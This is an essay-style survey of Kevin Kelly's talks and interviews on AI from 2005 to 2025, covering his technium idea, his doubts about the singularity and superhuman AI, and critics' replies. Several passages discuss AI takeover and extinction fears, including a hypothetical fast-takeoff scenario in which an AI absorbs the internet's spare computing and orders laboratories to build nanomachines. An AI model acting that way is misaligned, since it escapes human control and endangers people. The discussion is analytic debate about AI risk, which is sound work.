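# Kevin Kelly's interviews and talks on AI and the future

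## 2005 to 2014: technology as one planetary system, and doubts about the singularity

Kevin Kelly is an American writer and editor who has discussed machine intelligence in talks and interviews since the mid-2000s. He expects artificial intelligence (AI) to change almost everything people do, but he doubts that it will become a single superhuman mind that quickly remakes the world. He had set out his main reasons for doubting this by 2008, fourteen years before ChatGPT was released.

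Kelly left college in 1971 after one year and wandered Asia as a photographer, according to Zora Zine's *Kevin Kelly*. In 1984 Stewart Brand, founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, recruited him to edit a journal that soon became the Whole Earth Review, and Kelly stayed until 1990. He helped launch the WELL, an early online community, and then, in 1993, the magazine Wired, where he was executive editor until 1999. His book *Out of Control* (1994) is about systems with no central control, such as beehives. *What Technology Wants* followed in 2010. He also co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on the scale of centuries and hosted two of his most important talks of this period.

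The word he uses most is *technium*, his name for all human technology as one connected, self-reinforcing system. Kelly (2014), in *The Technium*, an interview with the online magazine Edge, used a pen to explain it. Making a pen takes perhaps a hundred technologies, including plastic, ink and ball bearings, and each of those may depend on a hundred more. Some of these dependencies are circular, since making a saw takes a hammer and making the hammer's handle takes a saw. The pen is not alive, but Kelly thinks the whole web of technologies behaves somewhat like a living thing and tends towards more complexity, specialisation and mind, whatever particular people want.

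*Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The *singularity* is the supposed point at which self-improving AI makes change so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence imminent and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. A version of the essay ran in the Whole Earth Review, Kelly's old journal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity in the 2040s. A *fast takeoff* is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, months or a few years.

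Kelly's own picture of the future is *protopia*, a state slightly better each year than the year before. Eklof (2024) traces the word to a post of 19 May 2011, in which Kelly wrote that he had never met a utopia he would want to live in. In the Edge interview, Kelly granted that new technologies create almost as many problems as they solve, but he said the gain comes from the extra choice each one brings. A stone hammer can build or kill, and nobody had that choice before the hammer. He estimated the net improvement at about one per cent a year, compounded. At that rate things get twice as good in about seventy years, which is much slower than the change a singularity implies.

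### From a seventh kingdom to the One Machine

Kelly gave his first talk on what technology wants, *How technology evolves*, at the TED conference in Monterey, California, in February 2005. By "wants" he meant inherent trends, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, who treats organisms as vehicles for their genes. According to Amara's transcript, Kelly named five long-run trends in living things: they spread everywhere, diversify, specialise, grow more complex, and live more and more among other living things. He found the same trends in tools and proposed technology as a seventh kingdom of life, beside the six that biologists then counted.

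Kelly said that technologies, unlike species, do not die out. He had taken a page of the 1895 Montgomery Ward mail-order catalogue and found every item on it still in production, but this was a single page that he chose himself. Two years later he allowed exceptions such as Greek fire, an ancient weapon whose recipe nobody now knows. He had also looked at historical bans on technologies and concluded that they only delay a technology, and for shorter and shorter periods. He skipped the objections, telling the audience he had no answer to deforestation or to the existence of bad technologies.

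If bans only delay a technology, people still have to raise it well, and Kelly has compared this task to parenthood ever since. Kelly (2007), in *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, called the technium a child of humanity that people must train in good values and then let go. He thought this was hard because people do not know what they want. Researchers now call a narrower version of this problem alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers and users intend. Joseph Reagle's critical review of the 2010 book, *What Technology Wants*, objected to the theory's foundations. Reagle thought Kelly meant the title almost literally, with a technium that has considerable autonomy and seeks its own advancement. He also pointed out that the theory rests on a belief in inherent progress in biological evolution, which Kelly himself concedes is unorthodox.

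By late 2005 Kelly had moved from describing technology as a kingdom to describing it as a computer. The summary line of his newspaper article *Unto us the Machine is born* (2005) predicted that a global artificial consciousness would end the internet as people knew it by 2015. The following March he spoke at the Long Now Foundation on the next hundred years of science. According to Brand's summary, *The Next 100 Years of Science* (2006), he predicted that scientific method would change more in the next fifty years than it had in the past four hundred, and that biology would lead the century. He also predicted a flood of data, growing 66 per cent a year while physical production grows 7 per cent. He said that all the world's computers were becoming one machine and that "we are the machine." During questions, an audience member predicted a paper written entirely by computers, with no author.

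Kelly gave figures for the machine in October 2006 at PopTech, a conference in Maine. Zuckerman (2006), in *Kevin Kelly on technological determinism*, recorded them the same day: a billion PCs, a million emails a second, a trillion web links and a quintillion transistors. Kelly compared the links to the synapses of a human brain and the transistors to its neurons, and noted that brains do not double in size every two years. He predicted that the web would pass human beings in computing power some time between 2020 and 2040.

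The neuron part of the comparison is wrong as Zuckerman recorded it. A brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, so a quintillion transistors is about ten million times as many. Kelly's 2008 piece for Wired, *Infoporn: Tap Into the 12 Million Teraflop Handheld Megacomputer*, gave the ratio as a million and changed the forecast to processing power equal to all seven billion human brains by 2040. If enough transistors made a mind, the web would have overtaken us long before either talk. A reader objected under Zuckerman's report that large computing capacity is not the same as high intelligence, which seems right.

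### The planetary superorganism of 2014

On 12 November 2014 Kelly returned to Long Now to develop the One Machine from a poetic idea into something a scientist could study. A superorganism is a group of agents that together behave in ways none of them does alone. Kelly (2014), in *Technium Unbound*, told the audience that he had looked for a technical definition on Wikipedia and found a good one, which turned out to be a quotation from him.

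His first examples of superorganisms were beehives, termite mounds and coral reefs. He said such things tend to regulate themselves, follow regular scaling laws across sizes, never come to rest, and do things that none of their parts do. He then turned to how much each tool depends on others. The artist Thomas Thwaites had tried to build a toaster from raw ore and oil. It cost about two thousand dollars, compared with thirty for one from a shop, and ran for thirty seconds. Kelly argued that anything complex depends on a network of other technologies, which in turn depends on a larger network. He reasoned that a cell is alive although none of its molecules is, so a web of lifeless switches might also act in lifelike ways.

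Brand's account of *Technium Unbound* lists a quintillion transistors, 55 trillion links, 100 billion clicks a day and a thousand communication satellites, with only a quarter of all energy going directly to people. The announcement of the talk gave 80 quintillion transistor chips. Kelly said on stage that such figures "don't really mean anything". He cared more about the biological parallels. Data centres use nearly as much power per kilogram as animals do, around ten watts. The physicist Geoffrey West had found that cities grow without limit because their output rises faster than their size, whereas companies fall just short of that ratio and eventually collapse. Kelly said nobody had done the calculation for the technium, which left one of his four marks without its central number.

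Kelly ranked superorganisms in four levels, from a large machine to something autonomous like a starfish, then something intelligent like a mouse, and finally something conscious. He placed the technium just above the lowest level, calling it "a planet-sized mushroom" with perhaps a little autonomy. The newspaper had advertised a global consciousness for 2015, but Kelly gave this more modest assessment only weeks before that year began.

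Kelly himself sent in the best question of the evening for Brand to read out: what would count as evidence that there is no superorganism? He had no good answer. Perhaps, he said, it would count against him if people connected enough things for long enough and could explain everything that happened. He made one prediction, that a million people would gather physically, without planning, within ten years, but he doubted that this would convince anybody. The idea was still "on the edge of poetry". The toaster supports his claim about interdependence well enough, but not the claim that there is an organism.

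Kelly disliked the term AI and preferred "artificial smartness", delivered over the internet as a service that improves as more people use it. His example was a Google system that had looked at stills from about a million YouTube clips and produced a picture of a cat without being told about cats. He expected powerful AI to emerge at the level of the superorganism rather than in a standalone machine or company. He thought it would be valuable because it would think differently from people, and some physics might be beyond human minds alone. He and the neuroscientist David Eagleman were working out what evidence would persuade a sceptic that there was a superintelligence on the internet, but they had not found any such evidence.

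Kelly also distinguished two versions of the singularity. He rejected Kurzweil's strong version, in which a smart machine builds a smarter one, and so on until every problem is solved. He accepted a weak version, in which people build something at a larger scale and cannot imagine beforehand what it will be like.

### Why a singularity might show only in hindsight

That distinction dates from February 2006, when Kelly published the essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which raises four objections to Kurzweil. The first is that superintelligence may not deliver immortality. The second is that minds may be unable to bootstrap. One kind of mind might be able to imagine another kind of intelligence but not build it, a second might build only its equal, and only a third could build a smarter mind that could in turn build one smarter still. People assume they are the third kind, but nobody has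 shown that they are. Kelly's third objection is mathematical, and his fourth concerns what anyone inside a great transition can see.

The mathematics is simple for pure exponential growth. Let a quantity double every *d* years:

x(t) = A · 2^(t/d)

Now look at the same curve from *s* years later:

x(t + s) = 2^(s/d) · x(t)

Kelly called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential curve, because moving along such a curve only multiplies it by a constant. If the doubling time is two years, a viewer ten years later sees the same curve 32 times taller, and relabelling the vertical axis makes the two views identical. The curve seems to form a wall at the right-hand edge of the chart because the chart stops there, so a viewer in 1990 would have seen a wall in 1990.

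Kelly made his point less clear by basing part of it on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes and time measured backwards from the present. Because of how it is drawn, such a chart always puts infinity at "now". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, rightly said that extending the chart's line is invalid. Kelly's argument from rescaling does not depend on the chart.

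It does need the growth to be exponential, and some growth is faster. Take

x(t) = C / (T − t)

which reaches infinity at the finite date *T*. Sixteen years before *T* the next doubling takes eight years, the one after that four, then two, then one. Shifting this curve in time brings *T* closer and does not merely rescale it, so *T* is a special point. Vinge's story, as Kelly himself retells it, has this shape: smarter computers design their successors, and the loop keeps speeding up. No real quantity gets to infinity, since something runs out first, but the steepening beforehand could be real. Against Vinge, then, Kelly needs his objection about bootstrapping, and the one about exponentials does no work.

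An exponential can be fast even though no point on its curve is special. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, a 2026 essay, Kelly estimates that the cost of a given AI capability halves every six or seven months. At that rate, the cost falls by a factor of roughly 400 to 1,000 in five years.

Kurzweil agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. He had taken the metaphor from the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not from the idea of infinity. He gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Its growth from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 interested a few thousand scientists. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looked the same on a logarithmic chart but changed the world, because of what a network of that size could do. Similarly, AI ability could rise smoothly past the level of a good research scientist, and passing that level would still matter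 a great deal.

Kelly thought his fourth objection was the most important. He argued that people inside a change of level cannot perceive it, because the concepts they would need belong to the new level. He told a story about cavemen around a fire, one of whom notices that they are talking but cannot get the others to see what he means. In Kelly's view, language changed everything, but the change felt continuous to the people acquiring it. He therefore expected the next hundred years to feel ordinary even as something new developed.

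It is psychologically plausible that people cannot perceive a great transition while living through it. But this is little guide to how fast a transition would be, since one that took three years might feel as ordinary from day to day as one that took three thousand. Nor should the idea reassure readers, because if it is true, the fact that life feels normal is no evidence against a transition being under way.

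### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, published in September 2008, Kelly (2008) attacked a scenario of rapid progress then circulating among believers in the singularity. In it, a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later has the parts for a self-assembling nanomachine. Kelly thought a machine smarter than people was probably possible, might well appear by 2045, and would most likely come from Google, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after it appeared.

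Kelly uses the word *thinkism* for the belief that intelligence alone is enough to solve problems quickly. He argued that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading everything already published, because the published experiments do not contain the answer. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. New data come from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Kelly granted that a computer could simulate a cell faster than life, but somebody would still have to check the simulation against real cells, at their speed. He concluded that discovery would speed up, perhaps a great deal, but would still not be instant. He made the same case aloud in 2014, complaining that Kurzweil's plan goes from smart AI to immortality with "a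 lot in between" left out.

The strength of Kelly's argument depends on how much of scientific work is thinking. Suppose a drug project takes ten years. If thinking accounts for 10 per cent of that time, infinitely fast thought would cut the project to nine years. If thinking accounts for 90 per cent, it would cut the project to one year. Kelly suspected that thinking was "maybe even a small part" of science, which is close to the first case, but he offered no measurement. Even in that case, his argument is much stronger against the two-day scenario than against a takeoff lasting several years.

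The calculation also assumes that the years of laboratory work are fixed. *Think Twice* (2013), a long blog post and the fullest reply, denies this. It accepts that science needs experiments but argues that a superintelligence could choose them better and run them faster, in parallel and on less material. Robots already test 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A more intelligent mind might learn as much from ten experiments as a less intelligent one would from a thousand. It might also need less knowledge than Kelly supposes, since repairing the damage of ageing may not require a full understanding of the cell. Once experiments have confirmed part of a simulation, that part can run at computer speed.

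These replies differ in strength. Parallel testing shortens a search through many candidates, but it cannot shorten a single test. A thousand five-year survival trials run side by side still take five years, unless someone finds an early sign that reliably predicts survival. Choosing better experiments saves more time. If the nine laboratory years in the example consist of three rounds of three years, each planned from the results of the last, then an AI that gets it right in the first round saves six years. The real dispute is whether insight can replace that much trial and error, and the evidence in *Think Twice* is thin. It cites a study in which half the people recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels. But they already knew Napoleon's face, and a scientist looking for an unknown mechanism has no familiar pattern to recognise.

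Kelly had described many of these methods himself. In *Speculations on the Future of Science*, his write-up of the 2006 Long Now talk, he predicted robots that would make and test millions of variants of a material, proteins bred over many generations towards a desired function, experiments that change course as results come in, and deep simulation in every field. So he and his critics agree on most of the means but disagree about how much calendar time research would still take with all of them in use.

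In some fields, research may involve very little waiting on physical experiments. The same write-up raises the possibility of discovering new algorithms by generating programs automatically and running each against the problem. Those experiments are computations, so their speed does not depend on how fast cells grow. Mathematical proofs do not need a laboratory either. AI research is partly like this, because most of its experiments run on computers, though they still take time, chips and electricity. Kelly's 2008 examples came from biology and physics, where his argument is strongest, but a fast takeoff would begin in software.

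## 2015 to 2019: AI as a cheap utility, and the case against a superhuman mind

In 2016 Kelly gave three talks on the ideas in his new book, *The Inevitable*, which describes twelve trends he expected to shape the next thirty years. He spoke at SXSW, a film, music and technology festival in Texas, on 14 March, at TEDSummit around the time the book came out in June, and at the Long Now Foundation on 14 July. In *Presentations*, his list of talks, Kelly mistakenly puts the SXSW talk in 2015. He puts the TEDSummit talk in December 2016, which is probably when TED posted the video. All three talks were hopeful and treated AI as a service that people would buy and use much as they use electric power.

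### A second Industrial Revolution

At TEDSummit, in *How AI can bring on a second Industrial Revolution*, Kelly said that technology moves in inevitable directions, though he does not claim to foresee particular products. He compared it to rain falling into a valley, where nobody can predict the path of one drop but every drop goes downhill. Telephones were inevitable, he said, but the iPhone was not. He thought that making things smarter, which he called "cognifying", was one of the inevitable directions.

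Kelly said that human and animal muscle did all the work before the Industrial Revolution. Then engines supplied artificial power, a grid carried it to every farm, and a farmer could turn a hand pump into an electric one. Adding AI would make it a smart pump. A car with 250 horsepower would gain "250 minds", and the next 10,000 start-ups would plan to "take x and add AI". He told the audience that Google was already selling AI at six cents per hundred requests. Monheit reported in *Inevitable tech forces that will shape the future* that Kelly predicted at SXSW that distant data centres would make AI in bulk and pipe it to customers on demand. This AI would consist of thousands of narrow intelligences, each suited to one kind of task, as a calculator is suited to arithmetic.

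Kelly's comparison of AI to electricity does not fit well with his forecast of thousands of separate intelligences. Electricity makes a good utility because it is the same at every socket, so one grid can run any appliance. Separate intelligences would be more like a catalogue of tools. A single service that could run the pump, the car and the office would be close to the general-purpose mind that Kelly doubts anyone will build. Electricity also makes no decisions, so the comparison does little to explain what an AI might do on its own.

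Kelly expected AI to create more jobs than it took. Robots would take over any task that can be defined in terms of efficiency. People would keep science, art, exploration and human relationships, all of which involve a lot of failure and wasted time, and their pay would depend on how well they worked with AIs. He cited chess as evidence. Many thought the game was finished after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, but by 2016, Kelly said, the best player was a team of a human and an AI. He said the same of medical diagnosis. But a team beats its machine only while the human corrects more mistakes than they introduce. If the machine keeps improving, it may eventually do better without the human's help.

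In his Long Now talk, according to Brand's summary for the Long Now Foundation (2016), Kelly expected people to become "cyber-centaurs", humans and AIs that depend on each other, and said that everyone would have to keep upgrading to keep up. Asked what worried him, he named cyberwar, which had no rules, and thought it might take disasters to produce some. He said that any other civilisation at our stage would have a world government, and that he had no idea how to get one.

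The writer Dylan Tweney, who was in the audience, published his objections the next day in *A future we may not want*. He admired Kelly's earlier book but found this talk superficial and the future it described disturbing. Kelly had said that ownership mattered less and less, since Uber owns no cars and Airbnb no property. Tweney replied that such companies care very much about owning the marketplace. He complained that Kelly had left out rising temperatures, the loss of species and the concentration of wealth, any of which might upset a trend that looks inevitable from inside the technology industry. He also objected that Kelly had given people no way to choose among futures or to judge whether this one was good. The point about ownership also applies to Kelly's electricity comparison, because a grid has an owner. If everyone rents intelligence from a few data centres, the companies that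 run them can set the price and the terms.

### Five answers to the fear of extinction

The question Kelly heard most after his talks on AI was whether computers would become so much smarter than people that they would take all the jobs and resources, and humans would go extinct. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), an essay published in Wired on 25 April, argues that this fear rests on five assumptions, none of them based on evidence, and counters each with what Kelly called a heresy.

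| Assumption | Kelly's answer |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| AI will be general-purpose, like a human mind | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either |
| Human intelligence can be made in silicon | Cost will limit the imitation of human thought in other materials |
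| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The claim about dimensions does not say how fast AI is improving, and Kelly takes up speed later in the essay. He found that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but saw no sign that the resulting intelligence was. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil wrote back that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more complexity than the last. This is easy to put in symbols. If effort grows as R(t) = R₀ · gᵗ and reaching level *n* takes an effort of cⁿ, then the level reached by time *t* is

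n(t) = log R₀ / log c + t · (log g / log c)

which is a straight line. If effort doubles every year and each level takes four times the effort of the one before, AI gains one level every two years.

Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, and he was right that it is not exponential. But a straight line that keeps rising eventually passes the human level, and Kurzweil told Kelly he still expected that by 2029. The experts Kelly consulted agreed that nobody had a metric for intelligence. This also weakens his evidence, because without a metric it is as hard to show that growth is not exponential as to show that it is.

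Kelly's argument about silicon starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to mean that all computers above a certain threshold can carry out the same computations, given unlimited memory and time. Real computers have neither, so Kelly argued that two very different machines will not think alike in real time. The only way to get very human thought, he said, is to run it on something very like human tissue, and by then it would be cheaper to have a baby. But the limit on time favours whichever machine is faster, which need not be the brain. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also notes that a superintelligence need not be like us or be unlimited. It only has to outperform us, and it could do so even if all five of Kelly's answers were true.

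The same reply answers Kelly's argument about infinity. He noted that temperature, space and speed are all finite, inferred that reason is too, and asked how anyone knows that humans are not already at the maximum. The computer scientist Stuart Russell listed this argument among those that "hardly merit refutation". The speed of light is finite, but it is far higher than the speed of the fastest runner. Kelly's question is fair, but he gives no reason to think that the limit is near the human level. He himself says that calculators and search engines have already surpassed people in particular skills.

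In his answer on progress, Kelly repeated his case against thinkism and added that a model runs faster than the thing it models only because it leaves something out. He argued that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He is probably right about complete simulations, but a useful one can omit nearly everything. Astronomers can calculate centuries of eclipses in moments because a planet's chemistry has almost no effect on its orbit. It is still unclear how much of a cell a medical simulation can ignore. Kelly also applied his case against thinkism to AI itself, saying that a machine cannot invent a smarter machine just by thinking hard, because that too takes experiments, data and trial and error. However, most of the experiments involved in building AI run on computers.

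### Do many dimensions rule out a superhuman mind?

Most debate about the essay has concerned its claim that intelligence is not a single quantity. Kelly thinks people picture intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, geniuses near the top and AI about to climb past them. He compares this with the old idea of evolution as a ladder. Every living species has had the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so bacteria are as highly evolved as humans. He then asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has a scientific way to do this. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways.

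A small example shows how much follows. Score three minds on memory, arithmetic and planning:

- A = (9, 3, 5)
- B = (4, 8, 5)
- C = (10, 9, 7)

If one mind has a better memory and another is better at arithmetic, neither is smarter until someone decides how much each skill counts. Kelly is right about cases like this. But a third mind that beats both at everything is smarter than either, however the skills are weighted, as long as each counts in a mind's favour. Having many dimensions therefore means that some pairs of minds can't be ranked, but others still can.

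The CITP reply makes the point with baseball. Playing centre field is many-dimensional, since it requires running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting with accuracy and power, but every major-league centre fielder is better than the blogger at all of these. A reader commented that people know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, and asked whether the same is true of intelligence. That is a good question about how anyone would recognise a superhuman mind, but it doesn't give a reason to think one cannot exist.

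Kelly could say that a mind like C is very unlikely. In the TED talk he guessed that human minds contain perhaps a hundred types of intelligence. If minds were drawn at random and their scores on *n* skills were independent, the probability that a given mind would beat a given rival at every skill would be 1/2ⁿ. For a hundred skills, that is less than one in 10³⁰. But engineers choose which of an AI's skills to improve rather than drawing them at random, and more memory or better learning can raise many scores at once.

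Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that a machine would not have to outperform humans at everything to be dangerous. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive because humans allow it. Russell measures danger by what a mind can bring about, which matters more to anyone worried about extinction than a complete ranking of intelligence.

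*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) had already parodied this kind of reasoning, with seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. It is dated 1 April, more than three weeks before Kelly's essay, so it cannot be a reply to him. One proof is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Another is that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together, which is much like the argument from chess teams. The parody shows that the form of the argument is faulty, since cranes and ships plainly are larger than people, but not that intelligence resembles size. Kelly could fairly answer that height and weight have units while intelligence has none.

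### Engineering trade-offs

Kelly therefore has to explain why nobody could build a mind like C. He cites an engineering maxim: "You cannot optimize every dimension." A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none of them very well, and a mind that tried to do everything would lose to specialists. He thinks human intelligence is specialised too, shaped by what our ancestors needed to survive, and that it sits in one corner of the space of possible minds, or all the ways a mind could work.

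In the scores above, A and B each have 17 points in total. If every mind had exactly 17 points to divide among its skills, none could beat A at one skill without falling behind it at another, and Kelly would be right. But C has 26 points. A specialist with all 26 in arithmetic would easily beat C at arithmetic, as the maxim predicts, yet C would still beat A and B at every skill. Trade-offs limit what a mind can do with given resources, but a data centre can add more chips and power, while a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food.

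Some trade-offs might remain however large the budget. Perhaps a mind that questions every assumption cannot also act quickly, or one that never forgets is bad at seeing what matters. If human strengths conflicted in these ways, a machine might have to give up some of them to gain others. Kelly does not identify any such conflict, and his own list of possible minds makes his position harder to defend. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), in the version on his blog The Technium, includes a mind like a human one but faster, and a general problem-solving mind without self-awareness. It also includes the central idea of the singularity, a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still.

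Kelly also defends his view with the history of machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average human at everything physical. He expects the same of AI, with different systems surpassing people at many skills, yet "no one entity will do all we do better". He may well be right about how AI develops, but for safety, whether one owner, or one program that calls on the others, can direct all the systems matters more than whether one machine has all the abilities.

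Kelly ended by admitting that he could be wrong. He put the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero" and supported efforts to build friendly AI with values that match ours. This concession fits badly with his opening claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because a meaningless outcome can't have a probability. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which deserves some attention but should not govern climate policy or city planning. Russell used an asteroid to argue the opposite, saying that if astronomers found one on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. The two disagree about the odds, since Kelly has in mind an asteroid that nobody has seen and Russell one that astronomers are already tracking.

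### Conversations about minds and consciousness

In his essay, Kelly named the writer Sam Harris among the people who thought the extinction scenario could very likely come true. On 30 June 2017, Harris released *Landscapes of Mind*, a podcast conversation with Kelly. They talked for an hour and three-quarters about the nature of intelligence, the singularity and artificial consciousness.

Kelly told the writer Byron Reese around 2018, in Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Kevin Kelly*, that mind, life and consciousness are matters of degree and come in many varieties. He said bacteria have a little awareness, grasshoppers have some, and machines already have "some level of consciousness". In 2016 he had suggested that makers might advertise self-driving cars as "consciousness-free", because a car drives better if it isn't distracted by worries about the stove. The two remarks are compatible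 if a car has very little consciousness, but he gave no test for how much any machine has.

Reese asked what becomes of human rights if nothing about humans is special. Kelly answered that people would extend rights to machines, along with responsibilities, and that a being's standing should depend on its agency, meaning how much difference it can make in the world. Reese asked whether an iPhone then has more moral worth than a hammer, and Kelly said yes. Reese asked whether taking an antibiotic is a kind of genocide, and Kelly said it was, though without the same meaning or consequences. When Reese pointed out that nobody ranks human beings this way, Kelly called the question profound and said people have agreed not to make such calculations about themselves because nobody could make them without bias.

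That reply creates a problem for his standard. If people can differ in agency and still have equal worth, then something besides agency must matter, and the capacity to suffer is an obvious candidate. By Kelly's standard, a powerful machine that felt nothing would rank above a helpless animal in pain.

In the interview, Kelly also described all the AI that had impressed people in the previous five years as one type of cognition, perception, which recognizes patterns in images and sound. He thought other types, such as deductive logic and emotional intelligence, were still to come. He compared research to climbing a mountain that turns out to be higher with every step. He was inconsistent about what people would contribute. The show notes for Future Thinkers' *AI Will Make Humans Better, Not Irrelevant*, an interview about *The Inevitable*, list asking good questions as a human trait that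 AIs cannot replicate, whereas in his 2017 essay he expected AI to "ask questions no human would ask".

Reese challenged Kelly most on his optimism. Kelly expected 49 per cent of AI's effects to be terrible and 51 per cent to be good, and said that civilisation is built on this small difference, compounded over time. Reese called the figures an article of faith, since the split could as easily go the other way. Kelly answered that the balance had favoured progress for hundreds of years and would probably continue to do so. The historical record is reasonable evidence about ordinary technologies, whose harms people can notice and repair. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because people can examine the record only if extinction has not happened.

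## 2021 to 2025: generative AI as an intern and as an alien mind

In 2021 Kelly gave a TED talk arguing that optimists shape the future. He made the same argument four years later in Growth Manifesto's podcast interview *AI, Robots and the Future of Tech*. He said the piano, the microphone and the lights in the host's room were all once strange ideas that somebody believed could work. Kelly counts that belief as optimism, so in his view optimists made the present. He said that a good future will not come about by accident, and that people who want to shape it should choose to be more hopeful than they naturally are.

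Inventors need to believe in their inventions, whether those inventions are harmful or good. Some progress also comes from people who expect trouble. Kelly's own example of good regulation is DDT, an insecticide that once poisoned wildlife across whole farming regions. Health workers now use it sparingly against malaria, a change that needed people who thought something had gone wrong.

By 2023, Kelly was a daily user of the technology he had been forecasting. He told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Kevin Kelly on Advice, Travel, and Tech* (2023), that he was posting one image a day made jointly with AI. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, an AI trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Kelly had compared AI to electric power in 2016, but now he compared it to an intern and to an alien.

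### The universal intern

Kelly published a book of life advice in May 2023, and interviewers who invited him to discuss it also asked him about ChatGPT. That spring he appeared at SXSW, explained in EconTalk's *Kevin Kelly on Advice, AI, and Technology* (2023) why he was not worried about AI, and told The Creative Penn (2023), a podcast for authors, why he was optimistic about generative AI.

He described the intern most fully to the economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*. He called ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E "universal interns" because people gave them the work they would give a personal intern, such as a rough draft, some code, a summary of research, or ideas for a headline. Somebody has to check and improve an intern's work, and Kelly thought it was already embarrassing to publish the AI's work unedited. He said the models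 learn from everything people have made, most of it mediocre, so they produce something like the wisdom of the crowd and get things right only because they are average.

The wisdom of crowds actually works the other way. Suppose *n* people guess the weight of an ox, and their errors are independent, centred on zero and typically of size σ. The typical error of their average is

σ / √n

so the average of a hundred guesses is about ten times as accurate as one person's guess. A model that pooled human knowledge like this would beat most of the people it learned from. Kelly's explanation suits prose better, since nobody can average a hundred essays into a good one. But he also told Smith that some people are 10 or 100 times better than others at getting good work out of these tools, which would be odd if the tools could only turn out average work.

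Kelly described his own use of AI in *Transcript*, a 2025 interview with Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every. He calls himself a born editor and a reluctant writer, and he uses AI to start drafts, organise his material and find where he is most ignorant. For fun, he asked it to imagine Leonardo da Vinci, Martin Luther and Christopher Columbus snowed in at the same hotel. The AI suggested they would found a city in the New World based on science and religious freedom. Kelly had it write encyclopedia articles about the city, start ten novels set there, resolve the contradictions between them and design the covers. He does not intend to show the result to anyone, because the pleasure was in making it, and he expects most AI-generated art to have "an audience of one".

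Kelly praised the project's historical realism, but by his account the cast included Queen Victoria as a contemporary of the other three. She was born three hundred years after Leonardo died. The mistake may have been Kelly's, the machine's or the transcriber's.

Kelly told Smith that he knew of nobody who had lost work to an AI, and that people mostly worried about somebody else's job. This was weak evidence so soon after ChatGPT's release. He expected a few occupations, such as transcribing talks, to disappear and most others to change their mix of tasks. Two years later he predicted millions of new jobs. *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI*, by Peter Leyden, a journalist he had once hired at Wired, quotes him blaming "my lack of imagination" for not being able to list them. He did name the AI whisperer, someone unusually good at getting results from these systems,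 whom he compared to today's programmer.

When the Growth Manifesto host asked about retail work, Kelly wondered what share of people are baristas and doubted that replacing them would change much. He called collecting money "a waste of a human life", and thought customers would pay extra for a human barista or therapist. But retail is one of the largest employers in most rich countries, and a cashier who dislikes the work still needs the wage. The intern comparison raises another problem, because firms take on interns partly to train the people who will later do the checking. If AI does the interns' work, firms will need another way to train those people well.

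### Steering a technology by using it

Kelly told Smith that people steer technology at three levels. Individuals steer it by what they use and ignore. For example, viewers who preferred to watch on demand pushed television towards streaming. Engineers and entrepreneurs invent fixes, such as the vibrating phone. Governments regulate, which Kelly thought often necessary but usually premature. He argued that first impressions of a new technology are nearly always wrong, so early rules "tend to brake more than steer". He wanted regulators to wait for evidence as vivid as that against DDT, which took years to gather.

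He also wanted critics to ask "compared to what?" He thought the alarm about social media was overstated because cable news and talk radio also spread falsehoods. A reader commented under the interview that social media's reach and speed make it different in kind from radio.

Waiting for vivid evidence of harm before regulating makes sense when the harm builds up slowly and people can undo it. Kelly expected AI to be harder to steer than social media because it affects people's sense of who they are, but he did not discuss harm that is sudden or irreversible. His case for late regulation therefore depends on his belief that AI will not make a sudden jump.

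Cowen asked Kelly which technologies he would refuse to use. Kelly could think of none he would rule out completely, but he would not be first to try a brain-computer interface and would hesitate over heritable changes to human genes. He would wait to see how other people got on, which he called the Amish approach. Amish communities decide parish by parish whether to accept a technology. Many have accepted mobile phones, often simple flip phones, to keep in touch as families move far apart to buy cheap farmland.

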